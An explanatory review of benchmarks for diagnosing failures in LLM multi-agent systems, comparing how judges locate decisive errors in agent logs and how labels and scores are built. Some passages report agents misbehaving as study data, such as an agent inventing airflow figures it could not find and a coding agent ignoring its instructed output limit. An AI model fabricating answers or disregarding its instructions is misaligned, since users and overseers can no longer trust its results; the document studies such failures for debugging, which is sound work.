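Giving the judge the correct answer helped the step-by-step protocol on the short, algorithm-generated logs, raising its step accuracy from 15.3% to 25.5% and its agent accuracy from 26.0% to 35.2%. This makes sense, because a judge that has seen only the first three steps of the census run could otherwise mistake 31,200 for a reasonable figure. If it is told that the difference should be 6,400, it can calculate that Birch should have 38,900 inhabitants.

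Having the answer made little difference to the whole-trace judge. On the hand-crafted logs, it changed the number of correctly identified steps by about one for either protocol. Bakish and colleagues found no consistent benefit with newer models either, and the whole-trace accuracy of Claude Opus 5 on the algorithm-generated logs fell from 46.4% to 44.0% when it had the answer. One possible reason is that the answer draws the judge's attention to where the wrong result appears, which is often several steps after the decisive one.

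Longer logs made the task harder. In the longest group, with 93 to 130 steps, the 2025 judges' step accuracy was close to zero. Some fall is inevitable, since a random guess is right only about 1% of the time in logs of this length. The group is also small, with at most 20 of the 58 hand-crafted logs that *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* sorts by length. A judge whose true step accuracy was 10% could easily have found the decisive step in two or fewer of them.

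An engineer may not need the exact step, because starting to read a few steps too early soon leads to the error. When Zhang and colleagues accepted any answer within five steps of the label, accuracy rose to as much as 43.1%. The gain over 14.2% is less useful than it sounds, because the window is wide for most of these logs. Half of the hand-crafted logs have 32 steps or fewer, and in a log of 20 steps a random guess lands within five steps of the label almost half the time. Averaged over all 58 logs, guessing would succeed about a third of the time. A judge with 43.1% accuracy is only slightly better, and it saves the engineer substantial time only in the longest logs, where the exact scores were worst.

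### Reasoning models

Zhang and colleagues also tested two reasoning models, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1. Neither was accurate enough for practical use, and in some settings they did worse than simpler baselines. Zhang and colleagues concluded that failure attribution requires more than stronger reasoning or larger models.

This conclusion is out of date for short logs. Under the plain whole-trace protocol, Bakish and colleagues measured a step accuracy of 46.4% for Claude Opus 5 on the algorithm-generated logs, more than three times GPT-4o's in 2025. On the hand-crafted logs, the same model identified the correct step in 13 of 58 (22.4%), up from two or three in 2025. An engineer who followed its labels on long Magentic-One runs would still start at the wrong step more than three times out of four.

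## TRAIL: finding and classifying every error in a trace

TRAIL requires the judge to list every error in a trace, whether or not the error made the run fail, while Who&When requires only the one decisive step per run. For each error, the judge gives the identifier of the span where it occurs and one of 21 categories. The traces contain 5.68 errors on average, and the judge is not told how many to look for.

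A list of every error in a trace would be useful for debugging and counting failures, but it is hard to produce. In May 2025, the best judge got both the span and the category right for 18.3% of the annotated errors in web-research traces and 5.0% in software-repair traces. Later papers report much higher scores, but they don't all measure the same thing.

### Two agent systems and 21 kinds of error

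Deshpande and colleagues collected 148 traces and annotated 841 errors in them. Only 117 of the traces come from a multi-agent system, Hugging Face's Open Deep Research, in which a manager agent plans the work and a search agent browses the web. These traces are attempts at GAIA questions, with both agents running on OpenAI's o3-mini. In the other 31, a single agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote and executed Python code to work on tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark of real bug reports from GitHub.

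Deshpande and colleagues added restrictions to the coding agent's prompt, such as a limit on how much text the agent could print, to elicit more mistakes. The error rates in those traces partly result from that prompt, so they are a poor guide to how often coding agents fail in ordinary use.

The traces are in OpenTelemetry, a standard format for recording what a program does. Each trace is a tree of spans, in which the span for one step can contain a span for the model call and another for the tool call that followed. Of the 1,987 spans in TRAIL, 575 contain at least one error. To locate an error correctly, the judge has to copy the right span's identifier, a string of 16 letters and digits, from a log that may run to hundreds of thousands of tokens.

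| Group | Categories |
| --- | --- |
| Reasoning | Language-only hallucination; tool-related hallucination; poor information retrieval; tool output misinterpretation; incorrect problem identification; tool selection error; formatting error; instruction non-compliance |
| System execution | Tool definition issue; environment setup error; rate limiting; authentication error; service error; resource not found; resource exhaustion; timeout |
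| Planning and coordination | Context handling failure; resource abuse; goal deviation; task orchestration error |

The remaining category is for errors specific to the task's domain. TRAIL's list suits the census run better than MAST's does, because it includes tool output misinterpretation, which is the mistake the web searcher made at step 3. It also covers faults outside the agents, such as a web service that refuses requests.

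Formatting errors and instruction non-compliance make up 353 of the 841 errors in TRAIL (42%), while many of the system execution categories have only a few examples each.

When an error recurs, the judge has to mark its first occurrence, except for resource abuse (calling a tool too often), where it has to mark the last. If a judge correctly flags 12 needless searches as resource abuse but marks the first one, it gets no credit for the location.

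### Scoring a list of errors

Suppose each step of the census run is one span, and the planner had instructions to write numbers without commas. Its final answer, "14,100", then contains a formatting error as well. An annotator and a judge might produce these lists:

| Step | Reference label | Judge's label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | Tool output misinterpretation | Tool output misinterpretation |
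| 4 | None | Formatting error |
| 5 | Instruction non-compliance | Goal deviation |
| 6 | Formatting error | None |

Location accuracy does not depend on the categories. The reference has errors at steps 3, 5 and 6, and the judge flagged steps 3 and 5, so its location accuracy is 2 out of 3. Joint accuracy requires both the span and the category to match. They both match only at step 3, so joint accuracy is 1 out of 3.

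Category F1 ignores the locations. For each category, the scorer compares the traces in which the reference has that error with the traces in which the judge reported it, and combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

It then averages over the categories, giving more weight to those that occur in more traces. With a single trace, each category scores either 1 or 0. Here, tool output misinterpretation and formatting error score 1 and instruction non-compliance scores 0, for an average of 0.67. The wrongly reported goal deviation has no weight in this example, but over many traces it would lower that category's score.

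*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) explains that TRAIL's official scorer computes location and joint accuracy as recall. False alarms therefore don't lower either score, and a judge that flagged all six steps of the census run would have a location accuracy of 100%. Flagging every span in the real data would also score 100%, although only 29% of spans contain an error. Labelling every span as both a formatting error and instruction non-compliance would match roughly 42% of the errors on joint accuracy, more than twice the best score of May 2025. Category F1 penalises false alarms, but at most once per category in each trace.

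### Results in 2025

Deshpande and colleagues gave each judge the whole trace and the list of categories in one call. They tested eight models, and these five had the highest joint accuracy on GAIA:

| Judge | GAIA: category F1 | GAIA: location | GAIA: joint | SWE-bench: category F1 | SWE-bench: location | SWE-bench: joint |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.389 | 54.6% | 18.3% | 0.148 | 23.8% | 5.0% |
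| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.337 | 37.2% | 10.0% | 0.213 | 6.0% | 0% |
| o3 | 0.296 | 53.5% | 9.2% | Too long | Too long | Too long |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.254 | 20.4% | 4.7% | Too long | Too long | Too long |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.218 | 10.7% | 2.8% | 0.166 | 0% | 0% |

The paper's headline figure of 11% for Gemini 2.5 Pro is close to the plain average of 18.3% and 5.0%. GAIA supplies nearly four times as many traces, so an average over traces would be about 15.5%.

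o3 found almost as many of the annotated spans as Gemini 2.5 Pro, but its joint accuracy was half as high, so it more often chose a different category for the right span. More reasoning helped it find spans: its location accuracy rose from 33.1% at the lowest reasoning setting to 53.5% at the highest. Joint accuracy was best at the medium setting, at 10.4%.

Three of the eight models, o1, o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, could not process the SWE-bench traces, the shortest of which has about 120,000 tokens. Among the traces that fit in the models' context windows, longer ones had lower scores. The correlation between length and location accuracy was −0.38, so length accounted for about a seventh of the variation in accuracy. Some of the length is avoidable, because the logs repeat earlier messages. In *What Is Your Agent's GPA?*, Jia, Huang and colleagues (2025) kept only the new messages in each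 span before passing the traces to their judges.

Context handling failures were the hardest category, and every model except Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored zero or close to it. In one SWE-bench trace, the agent lost track of the 500-character limit in its instructions and printed a tool's whole output. That span looks normal by itself, so a judge can catch the error only by comparing the output with the limit stated at the beginning of the log.

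### Grading a whole run

The annotators and the judges also rated each trace from 1 to 5 for reliability, security, instruction adherence and planning. On GAIA, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's overall ratings had a correlation of 0.74 with the human ratings, the highest of any model, even though its joint accuracy was only 4.7%. Gemini 2.5 Pro was far better at finding errors, but its correlation was 0.46.

A judge can recognise a bad run without locating its errors, since an invented answer or a string of failed tool calls is reason enough for a low rating. Correlation is also unaffected by a constant bias, so a judge that rated every run one point too high would still correlate perfectly with the human ratings. The correlation of 0.74 is therefore evidence that a judge can sort runs from better to worse, which helps an engineer choose what to read first, but not that its average rating is right.

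The highest correlation on SWE-bench, 0.82 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, is less reliable. Deshpande and colleagues report a correlation of exactly 1.00 for each of the four separate ratings. Perfect agreement with people on several subjective ratings over some 30 traces is hard to believe. One possible explanation is that the model returned usable ratings for only a few traces, because a correlation calculated from two traces is always 1 or −1 when it is defined. On GAIA, all eight models have a perfect correlation for security, including Llama 4 Scout, whose other correlations were below 0.2. Most likely, almost every trace had the same security rating.

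### How consistent the human labels are

Four annotators with experience in software engineering and log debugging labelled the traces, and machine-learning researchers then reviewed their labels. Across 63 traces with 1,141 spans, the reviewers changed 5.31% of the GAIA spans and 5.63% of the SWE-bench spans. Deshpande and colleagues infer from this that agreement between annotators was high.

The change rate measures how often reviewers revised existing labels, whereas kappa between two independent annotators measures how often they agree beyond chance. Accepting a reasonable label is easier than arriving at the same one unprompted. Most spans also contain no error, so leaving them alone keeps the rate low. If 29% of the reviewed spans contained errors, as in the whole dataset, about 330 did, and the roughly 60 changes equal nearly a fifth of that number.

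*Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (Madvil, Dym and colleagues, 2026) reports several inconsistencies in TRAIL's labels. In one trace, the search agent kept calling its page-down tool with invalid arguments. The annotators placed the error in the tool's span at steps 4 and 5 but in the model's span at steps 6 and 7, although the cause was the same. A judge that always places the error in the model's span, because the model wrote the arguments, would be marked wrong on half of these locations.

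Some categories also overlap. When a model skipped a planned search and answered from memory, the annotators marked the same span as both goal deviation and instruction non-compliance. A judge that reports only one of these misses half of the reference labels for a mistake it correctly identified.

Other labels are wrong. One annotation marks an agent as repeating the same web search with an empty query, but the log contains two different queries. The agent made the second one broader because the tool recommended it.

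Missing labels are also a problem. Kartik, Sapra and colleagues (2025), in *AgentCompass*, report that their system found errors the annotators had missed. Category F1 counts such a correct finding as a false alarm if the annotators did not mark that category anywhere in the trace. Kartik and colleagues and Madvil and colleagues work for companies that sell evaluation tools, so they have an interest in blaming the labels, but anyone can check Madvil and colleagues' examples against the public traces.

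### Judging the trace in pieces

The low scores of May 2025 came from asking one model to read a whole trace, find and classify every error, and copy out each error's identifier in one call. Later systems divide this work. AgentCompass, for instance, first plans which spans to examine and then analyses them. It raised joint accuracy to 23.9% on GAIA but only to 5.1% on SWE-bench.

Jia and colleagues used specialised judges, such as one for plan quality and one for tool calls. On half of the GAIA traces, these judges identified 95% of the 281 annotated errors and located 86%, compared with 55% and 49% for a single judge. These figures aren't comparable with joint accuracy, because Jia and colleagues first sorted the errors into their own dimensions instead of using TRAIL's categories.

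In May 2026, Madvil and colleagues combined a bottom-up and a top-down view of the trace. In the bottom-up view, GPT-5.4 rates each model call on its reasoning and how well it follows instructions, and each tool call on whether it did its job. A low rating marks the span as failed. In the top-down view, GPT-5.4 looks at everything beneath an agent's span and rates the agent's planning, its choice and use of tools, and the completeness of its answer. Another model call then translates the failures into TRAIL's categories.

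One GAIA trace shows why both checks are useful. The agent had to find two airflow figures in a YouTube video and invented them. Both checks found the invented answer, but only the span-by-span check found the malformed tool calls. Only the top-down check found the irrelevant searches and needless repetition, which can't be seen from a single span.

The latest results, from October 2026, come from Sauron, a system by Sanayei and colleagues. It turns each category into a statement, such as "the trace contains no formatting error", and searches the log for evidence for or against it. A separate check compares each claim with the passage it cites, and only spans cited in verified claims count as locations. To deal with the inconsistent placement of errors, Sanayei and colleagues applied one rule before scoring any judge, which moves reasoning and planning errors to a model call and system execution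 errors to a tool call.

| Method | GAIA: category F1 | GAIA: location | GAIA: joint | SWE-bench: category F1 | SWE-bench: location | SWE-bench: joint |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, one call (May 2025) | 0.389 | 54.6% | 18.3% | 0.148 | 23.8% | 5.0% |
| AgentCompass (September 2025) | 0.309 | 65.7% | 23.9% | 0.232 | 25.0% | 5.1% |
| GPT-5.4, one call (May 2026) | 0.434 | 29.2% | 14.6% | 0.504 | 7.0% | 1.4% |
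| GPT-5.4, top down and span by span (May 2026) | 0.547 | 82.3% | 61.6% | 0.698 | 86.0% | 63.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, one call (October 2026) | 0.46 | 55% | 22% | 0.47 | 21% | 4% |
| Sauron with GPT-5.6 Sol (October 2026) | 0.53 | 73% | 44% | 0.68 | 43% | 10% |

Dividing the work helps. With the same model, the method of Madvil and colleagues located errors 2.8 times as accurately as a single call on GAIA and 12 times as accurately on SWE-bench. The comparison also favored the single call, because Madvil and colleagues excluded the traces that were too long for it, which were 6% of those on GAIA and 23% on SWE-bench.

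Stronger models made much less difference to single-call accuracy. Between May 2025 and October 2026, the table's best joint accuracy for a single call rose from 18.3% to 22% on GAIA and fell from 5.0% to 4% on SWE-bench. Step accuracy on the short logs in Who&When more than tripled over a similar period.

The gap between the two newest systems is suspiciously large. On the same SWE-bench traces, Madvil and colleagues report a joint accuracy of 63.8%, while Sanayei and colleagues report 10% with a newer model. A difference in scoring probably explains some of the gap. Madvil and colleagues define location and joint accuracy as the share of the judge's flags that are correct, which is precision, while the official scorer measures recall.

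Their results also fit better with the figures being precision than recall. The 841 errors lie in only 575 spans, so a method that gives each flagged span one category, as theirs appears to do, could match at most about 68% of the errors. A recall of 62% to 64% would be close to that limit, which is hard to reconcile with a category F1 of 0.55 on GAIA. If the figures are precision, most of the errors that the method reports are real and correctly labelled, but it may miss many others. Until someone scores both systems with the same program, 10% is the safer estimate of the share of errors a judge finds in long coding traces. The public leaderboard of Deshpande and colleagues doesn't resolve the question, since its entries all date from May 2025.

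Sauron's better results with GPT-5.6 Sol cost $841 for all 148 traces, or $5.68 per trace, about twice as much as the single call. With GPT-5.6 Terra, a cheaper model, Sauron cost $1.36 per trace, and its joint accuracy was 40% on GAIA and 7% on SWE-bench. TRAIL's human annotators earned $12.66 per trace, before any verification.

A developer who only wants to know how many traces contain each kind of error doesn't need the locations, so category F1 is the more relevant score. Single calls also do best on this measure. GPT-5.4 had an F1 of 0.504 on SWE-bench, while its joint accuracy was 1.4%. But if precision and recall are equal, an F1 of 0.5 means that the judge misses half of the traces with a given error and that half of its flags are wrong. Common categories also get more weight, so, as with MAST's pooled figures, a judge can get a respectable score while missing every timeout.

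## DoVer and MP-Bench: do people agree on the decisive step?

Inconsistent labels like TRAIL's cause more problems in Who&When, which counts only one answer per run as correct. If the label is step 12 and the judge names step 16, the judge may have misread the log, the annotators may have misread it, or both steps may be reasonable answers. A better judge would fix only the first problem.

In December 2025, Ma and colleagues reviewed some of the Who&When labels and built DoVer, a system that tests a suspected error by editing the run at that point and letting the agents continue. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, March 2026) introduced MP-Bench, a dataset of 289 runs, each labelled independently by three experts. Both studies attribute much of the judges' low step accuracy to the labels, which explain some of it, but less than either paper suggests.

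### A second look at the Who&When labels

Ma and colleagues first changed the judge's prompt. Numbering the steps produced most of the improvement. They also added a short version of the human annotators' guideline, which raised GPT-4o's step accuracy from 21% to 24% on the hand-crafted logs but lowered it from 40% to 35% on the algorithm-generated ones. With both changes, GPT-5 scored 46% on the algorithm-generated logs but only 24% on the hand-crafted ones.

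They then reviewed the labels of 29 hand-crafted runs on GAIA questions, asking four things about each:

| Question | Runs with the problem |
| --- | --- |
| Is there a clear error at the labelled step? | 7 without one |
| Could another step be justified, because the agents made several attempts? | 9 |
| Is it unclear which agent was responsible? | 5 |
| Did an outside error interfere? | 12, counting from the case notes |

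A problem with any of the first three made the label doubtful. This happened in 14 of the 29 runs, some of which had more than one problem.

In one of these runs, the agents had to find a picture in a NASA archive. The labeled decisive step is step 32, where the web surfer did not scroll to the bottom of the page as instructed. On the second attempt, the orchestrator told the web surfer to click a control that did not exist, and the web surfer clicked an unrelated one instead of reporting the problem. Two more attempts followed, and a correction in any of the four might have allowed the run to succeed.

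A label can be correct even when several repairs were possible, because the formal definition makes the decisive step the earliest one where a repair works. If scrolling down at step 32 would have led to the right answer, step 32 is decisive whatever happened later. But the annotators couldn't know whether scrolling down would have worked.

The judges did worse on the doubtful labels. GPT-5 matched 53% of the 15 accepted labels and 7% of the 14 doubtful ones, while GPT-4o matched 44% and 24%. (One sentence in the paper's appendix mistakenly reverses this comparison.) GPT-5 missed about 20 of the 29 labelled steps, 13 of them in doubtful cases. If it had matched doubtful labels as often as accepted ones, it would have missed only six or seven of the doubtful ones, so its lower match rate on doubtful labels accounts for about a third of all its misses.

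Even a third may be too high. Judges do worse on long logs however good the label is, and eight of the 14 doubtful runs go past step 80, while the accepted runs whose length is clear from the case notes all end by step 58. Ma and colleagues also began their review because the models' answers differed from the labels, and they don't describe hiding those answers from the reviewers. Someone who has just read a plausible alternative is more likely to doubt the original label.

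### Runs that crashed

The outside errors in the 12 runs came from the model provider's content filter, which stopped the system by rejecting a request. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports a text search of all the logs that found this crash in 26 of the 58 hand-crafted runs. In 25 of them, the script running the experiment then printed a final answer that no agent had written. Human annotators blamed the orchestrator, whose request had failed, in four of these 25 runs and another agent in 21. Another agent's earlier mistake may still have been decisive, but the annotators had no label for a run ended by a filter.

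Some of the crashes probably make the task easier. In five of the 15 accepted cases, the labelled step is where the filter intervened, and a judge can find an error message at the end of a log without understanding the run. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, calculated that always naming the last step matches 12% of the hand-crafted labels, more than any of the three protocols did in 2025. The dataset in *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) leaves out runs that failed only because a search service kept timing out.

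*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* also contains a second reading of 88 Who&When runs by Claude, which did not see the human labels. Claude chose the labelled step in 40 runs (45%) and was within one step of it in 52 (59%). It was looking for the origin of the failure, which can come before the decisive step, so it is not very surprising that it named an earlier step in 37 runs. The 11 runs in which it named a later step cast more doubt on the labels. In most of these, the labelled step was a real error that the agents later repaired, and a different error reached the final answer. In *Diagnosing with Insights*, Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026) similarly criticise the labels for typically marking the first potential mistake, even though capable agents often recover from early ones.

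### Three experts for every run

MP-Bench uses the same two agent systems and the same sources of questions as Who&When. It has 169 runs by Magentic-One, averaging 33 steps, and 120 by CaptainAgent teams, averaging 8. In and colleagues hired three experts through the freelance platform Upwork after interviews and a trial annotation. The work took about 346 hours.

Each expert independently reviewed every step, marked it as faulty or not, gave a reason and described what the agent should have done. The experts did not have to reach a consensus, so if one thought the agents should have searched the web before writing code and another found either order acceptable, both opinions stayed in the data.

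Of the steps that at least one expert marked, all three experts marked 16.2%, exactly two marked 27.8% and only one marked 56.1%. So when one expert marked a step, the chance that a particular other expert also marked it was about 48%.

That is low agreement, but the experts were asked to mark every incorrect action, including each repetition of the same mistake, rather than to choose a decisive step. A strict expert might mark ten steps and a lenient one three, and both might still pick the same step if asked which was decisive. MP-Bench is therefore good evidence that experts disagree about what counts as an error, but weaker evidence that they disagree about which error is decisive.

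### Scoring a ranked list

Since MP-Bench has no single right answer, the judge has to produce a ranking. In and colleagues run it three times on each log, ask for all the faulty steps, and rank the steps by how many of the three answers include them. They rank the human labels in the same way, by the number of experts who marked each step. The two rankings for the census run might look like this:

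| Rank | Experts' ranking | Judge's ranking | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Step 3 (marked by 3 experts) | Step 5 (marked by 2) | 1 |
| 2 | Step 5 (marked by 2) | Step 3 (marked by 3) | 0.63 |
| 3 | Step 1 (marked by 1) | Step 4 (marked by 0) | 0.5 |

The score is normalised discounted cumulative gain, or nDCG. Each step in the judge's list gets points equal to the number of experts who marked it, multiplied by a weight that falls with rank, 1 / log₂(rank + 1). The judge's list totals 2 × 1 + 3 × 0.63 + 0 × 0.5 = 3.89. The experts' own order, which is the best possible, totals 3 × 1 + 2 × 0.63 + 1 × 0.5 = 4.76. The nDCG is therefore 3.89 / 4.76 = 0.82.

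Under step accuracy, this judge would score zero, because its first choice was step 5 and the label is step 3. Its nDCG is higher, at 0.82, because it found both important steps. But nDCG tends to be high on short logs. Listing all six steps of the census run in random order would score 0.69 on average, so the judge did only 0.13 better than a random ordering.

The main results use a version of nDCG that considers only the first five steps and gives extra weight to those that more experts marked:

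| Judge | Magentic-One runs | CaptainAgent runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random ranking | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.29 | 0.67 |
| o3-mini | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.37 | 0.78 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.44 | 0.79 |

All the judges beat the random ranking. In and colleagues conclude that models can attribute failures, and that earlier results were poor because the benchmarks assumed a single correct answer.

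### Do models disagree the way experts do?

In and colleagues also found that GPT-5.1 often marked different steps across several runs on the same log, and that the runs differed about as much as the experts did. They take this as a sign that repeated sampling captures different points of view.

A model that is guessing also contradicts itself, so a similar amount of disagreement proves little. Stronger evidence would be that the model's answers varied on the same steps the experts disagreed about. The nDCG scores are some evidence for this, because a judge scores well only if the steps it marks most consistently are the ones most experts marked.

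Only Qwen3-8B, the weakest model, improved much at a higher temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. Between the lowest and highest settings, Claude Sonnet 4.5's nDCG went from 0.587 to 0.592, and GPT-5.1's was 0.552 at both. This is evidence against the idea that random variation brings out different points of view, because raising the temperature should then help noticeably.

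Combining different models helped more. One answer each from GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open-weight GPT-oss-120B gave an nDCG of 0.50 on the Magentic-One runs, compared with 0.44 for three answers from Claude. Models from different companies probably make different mistakes, and a vote cancels some of them. *ReCast* (2026) describes using such a vote to create reference labels for 1,496 failures. All three models agreed on 766 of them, two of the three agreed on another 346, and the remaining 384 were left for people to decide.

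### Is the single answer to blame?

MP-Bench does not settle whether forcing one answer caused the low scores of 2025, because too much else changed. The models are newer, the judge's answers come from three runs instead of one, and the prompt numbers the steps, which by itself had more than doubled GPT-4o's step accuracy on the Who&When logs. To find out how much of the improvement comes from the scoring, someone would have to score one set of answers both ways, but In and colleagues report no step accuracy for MP-Bench.

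Scoring each human expert against the other two would also help. Claude's 0.44 on the Magentic-One runs may be close to an expert's score or far below it. The data to calculate this exist, since each expert's labels are separate before the ranking combines them.

The review by Ma and colleagues is still the strongest evidence that requiring a single answer matters. In that review, the requirement explains perhaps a third of GPT-5's misses. But GPT-5 was also wrong on nearly half of the cases whose labels the reviewers accepted, and ambiguous labels can't explain those errors.

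### Editing the step and running it again

A developer with a failed run has to change something, and a list of debatable steps doesn't say what. However, a developer can try a change and see whether the run now succeeds, which makes it less important whether people agree. DoVer automates this:

1. Split the log into attempts, starting a new one wherever the agents make a new plan.
2. For each attempt, ask a judge which agent and step went wrong.
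3. Have a model write a correction, either to the orchestrator's plan or to its instruction to another agent.
4. Restore the system to its state at that step, insert the correction and let the agents continue. Do this three times.

The suspicion counts as confirmed if at least two of the three reruns succeed, and as refuted if the agents mostly carry out the correction but make little or no progress. If they do not carry it out, the result is usually inconclusive. The published Who&When logs lack the information needed to resume a run, so Ma and colleagues ran Magentic-One again on the same questions and corrected the new failures. Their results therefore test DoVer's suspicions, not the original human labels.

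| Questions | Attempts corrected | Reruns that succeeded | Confirmed | Refuted | Inconclusive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AssistantBench, from Who&When | 72 | 17.6% | 15.3% | 13.9% | 66.7% |
| GAIA, from Who&When | 99 | 17.6% | 16.2% | 21.2% | 57.6% |
| GAIA, other easy questions | 63 | 27.5% | 34.9% | 23.8% | 28.6% |

The remaining attempts were partly confirmed, meaning the run got further but still failed. On maths problems with a different agent system, 49% of reruns succeeded.

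In one refuted case, about the timetable of a Florida train, the judge blamed the web surfer for not finding a data file that it had already opened. DoVer told the web surfer to open the file, and it did, but the run still failed. In an inconclusive case, DoVer told the web surfer to jump to the bottom of an article, but it had no tool for that and scrolled down one page instead. After Ma and colleagues added such a tool and improved the handling of PDF files, DoVer could repair three runs that had been inconclusive.

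Some of the reruns would have succeeded without the correction. Who&When contains only failed runs, but when Ma and colleagues ran 57 of its questions again from the start, five succeeded (about 9%). Corrected runs succeeded 17.6% of the time, about twice as often. The model that writes the correction also has access to the right answer, so its instruction may help the agents more than fixing one mistake would.

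*ReplayRCA* controls for both problems. The judge can give the agent only one replacement action, with no other advice. The score also subtracts the success rate of reruns that repeat the agent's original action, which averaged 3.5% across the benchmark's failures. The best of 13 models still raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points, and five of the 62 failures were not fixed by any model. The tasks run in a simulated back office whose state the software can restore exactly, so these results are the best one could expect on live web pages.

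A restored state may not reproduce the original run. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) saved and restored 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools failed at random. The continuation differed from the live run in nine states when 5% of tool calls failed and in 20 states when 20% did. The saved copies had left out the random number generator's position in its sequence, and adding it removed every difference. The final grade never changed in this test, so the practical effect may be small, but Pakhomov and Nijkamp point out that DoVer and similar systems do not report how faithfully they restore a run.

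A successful rerun also establishes less than Who&When requires. It shows that correcting a step can save the run, but not that the step is the earliest one where a correction would. In the census run, a correction at step 5 would succeed but leave the web searcher's mistake in place.

Reruns can also show that some failures contain no action that made success impossible. Naagarajan and Streif replayed 596 failed runs of a customer-service agent and looked for the first action after which the task could no longer succeed. They found one in only 66 runs (11.1%). In the rest, the agent stopped while success was still possible, and the label marked the point where it gave up. Across other agents and benchmarks, the share of failed runs with such an action ranged from 0% to 87.4%. Their test is stricter than the definition in Who&When, under which giving up can itself be the decisive error.

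### How high could step accuracy go?

A judge is unlikely to match the labels more often than a careful person would, unless it has learned the habits of particular annotators. In the first round of labelling for *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), a later benchmark of the same kind, independent annotators had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step. Alpha, like kappa, corrects for chance agreement, which is low for steps in long logs, so two experts probably named the same step about two thirds of the time. Each would match the final label, settled by discussion, more often than that. If each independently matched it 80% of the time, they would agree with each other at least 64% of the time.

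The review by Ma and colleagues suggests a lower ceiling on judge accuracy for the hand-crafted logs in Who&When. An excellent judge would match the 15 accepted labels and perhaps half of the seven doubtful ones that mark a real error. It would rarely match the seven where the reviewers found no clear error. In total, it would match 18 or 19 of the 29 labels, or about 64%.

Both estimates are rough, and the second depends on one team's opinion of 29 runs. They suggest a realistic ceiling on accuracy of about 65% for the long logs, and 80% at most. There is no comparable data for the short logs, but their ceiling is probably higher because they have fewer steps to disagree about. GPT-5 scored 24% on the long logs and Claude Opus 5 scored 22%, so the judges could more than double their accuracy before disagreement among people became the main obstacle. A method that scored 90% on the long logs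 would more likely have learned the annotators' habits than found the cause of nearly every failure.

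## TraceElephant and Who&When Pro: complete inputs and planted errors

Disputed labels explain only part of the judges' low step accuracy. Two benchmarks from 2026 each remove one possible cause. TraceElephant adds the instructions and messages that each agent received before it acted, which the Who&When logs leave out. Who&When Pro, by Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026), needs no human labels because its builders planted errors in successful runs and so know which step made each run fail. Judges score higher on both benchmarks, but they still miss about 70% of the decisive steps on TraceElephant, and planted errors are easier to find than natural ones.

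### What each agent received

A Who&When log contains what each agent wrote but not the input it was responding to. Suppose that, in the census run, the software that passes messages between agents drops the year from the planner's request, so the web searcher receives only "find the population of Alder and Birch". The log shows the planner asking for 2021 figures and the searcher reporting 2011 figures, so a judge will blame the searcher. If the log also included inputs, the judge could see that the searcher never received the year.

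*Seeing the Whole Elephant*, the TraceElephant paper, estimates that developers can't reliably attribute at least 21% of the 184 Who&When failures from outputs alone. A judge that got only that 21% wrong would still score 79%, so missing inputs can't be the main reason for step accuracies of 15% or less.

TraceElephant contains 220 failed runs from 380 attempts. CaptainAgent teams produced 85 of the failures and Magentic-One produced 91, on questions from GAIA and AssistantBench. The other 44 come from SWE-agent, a single agent that tries to fix real software bugs. For those runs, the judge has to name a component, such as planning or tool use, instead of an agent.

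A small program between the agents and the model provider copies every request and response, so each step in the trace has its complete input, its output and the raw record of any tool call. The trace also includes the agents' prompts, their tools and the system's code. The systems can still be run, so a judge can resume a run with a changed input.

### Whose job was it to catch the mistake?

TraceElephant's labels follow a different rule from Who&When's. The decisive step is the earliest at which failure becomes inevitable, and a mistake does not count as decisive if a later agent has the job of catching it. In the census run, the checker has that job, so the label is the checker at step 5. A judge that applied the Who&When rule perfectly would choose the web searcher at step 3 and get both the agent and the step wrong.

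The formal version of the rule, taken literally, is stricter still, because it requires that no possible continuation succeeds. After step 5 the planner could still open the Birch page itself, so failure would become inevitable only at step 6. The annotators avoided this result by asking who was responsible for the check, which is sensible but leaves more to their judgment.

Three people, each with at least a year's experience building multi-agent systems, labelled the traces. The paper describes dividing the traces evenly among them, but also reports agreement between independent labels, which requires at least two people to label the same trace. It does not give the number of traces that had more than one label, so the step-level agreement of 0.64 may come from a small sample.

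### Complete logs against partial ones

The main experiments used GPT-4o as the judge and gave it the correct answer to the task. It worked in two ways: reading the whole trace in one call, or working as an agent that can list all the outputs, open the full record of any step and then submit an answer. The researchers also removed parts of the log:

| What the judge receives | Whole trace: agent | Whole trace: step | As an agent: agent | As an agent: step |
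| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everything | 62% | 28% | 66% | 30% |
| No description of the system | 55% | 21% | 57% | 23% |
| No inputs | 54% | 18% | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs only | 51% | 16% | 54% | 17% |

The paper's headline gain of up to 76.5% is the relative increase in step accuracy from 17% to 30%, which is 13 percentage points, or about 29 more traces out of 220. Agent accuracy rose from 54% to 66%, a relative gain of 22%. When it was not given the correct answer, the agentic judge identified the right agent in 59% of traces and the right step in 26%, even with complete logs.

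With outputs only, the whole-trace judge scored about the same as GPT-4o did on the short logs in Who&When, which suggests that the two benchmarks are similarly hard when the judge sees the same kind of log. Complete inputs would not necessarily raise scores on Who&When by 13 points, though. TraceElephant's annotators used the inputs to choose their labels, so a judge without them has less information than the annotators had. The experts who labelled Who&When worked from the same outputs as the judge.

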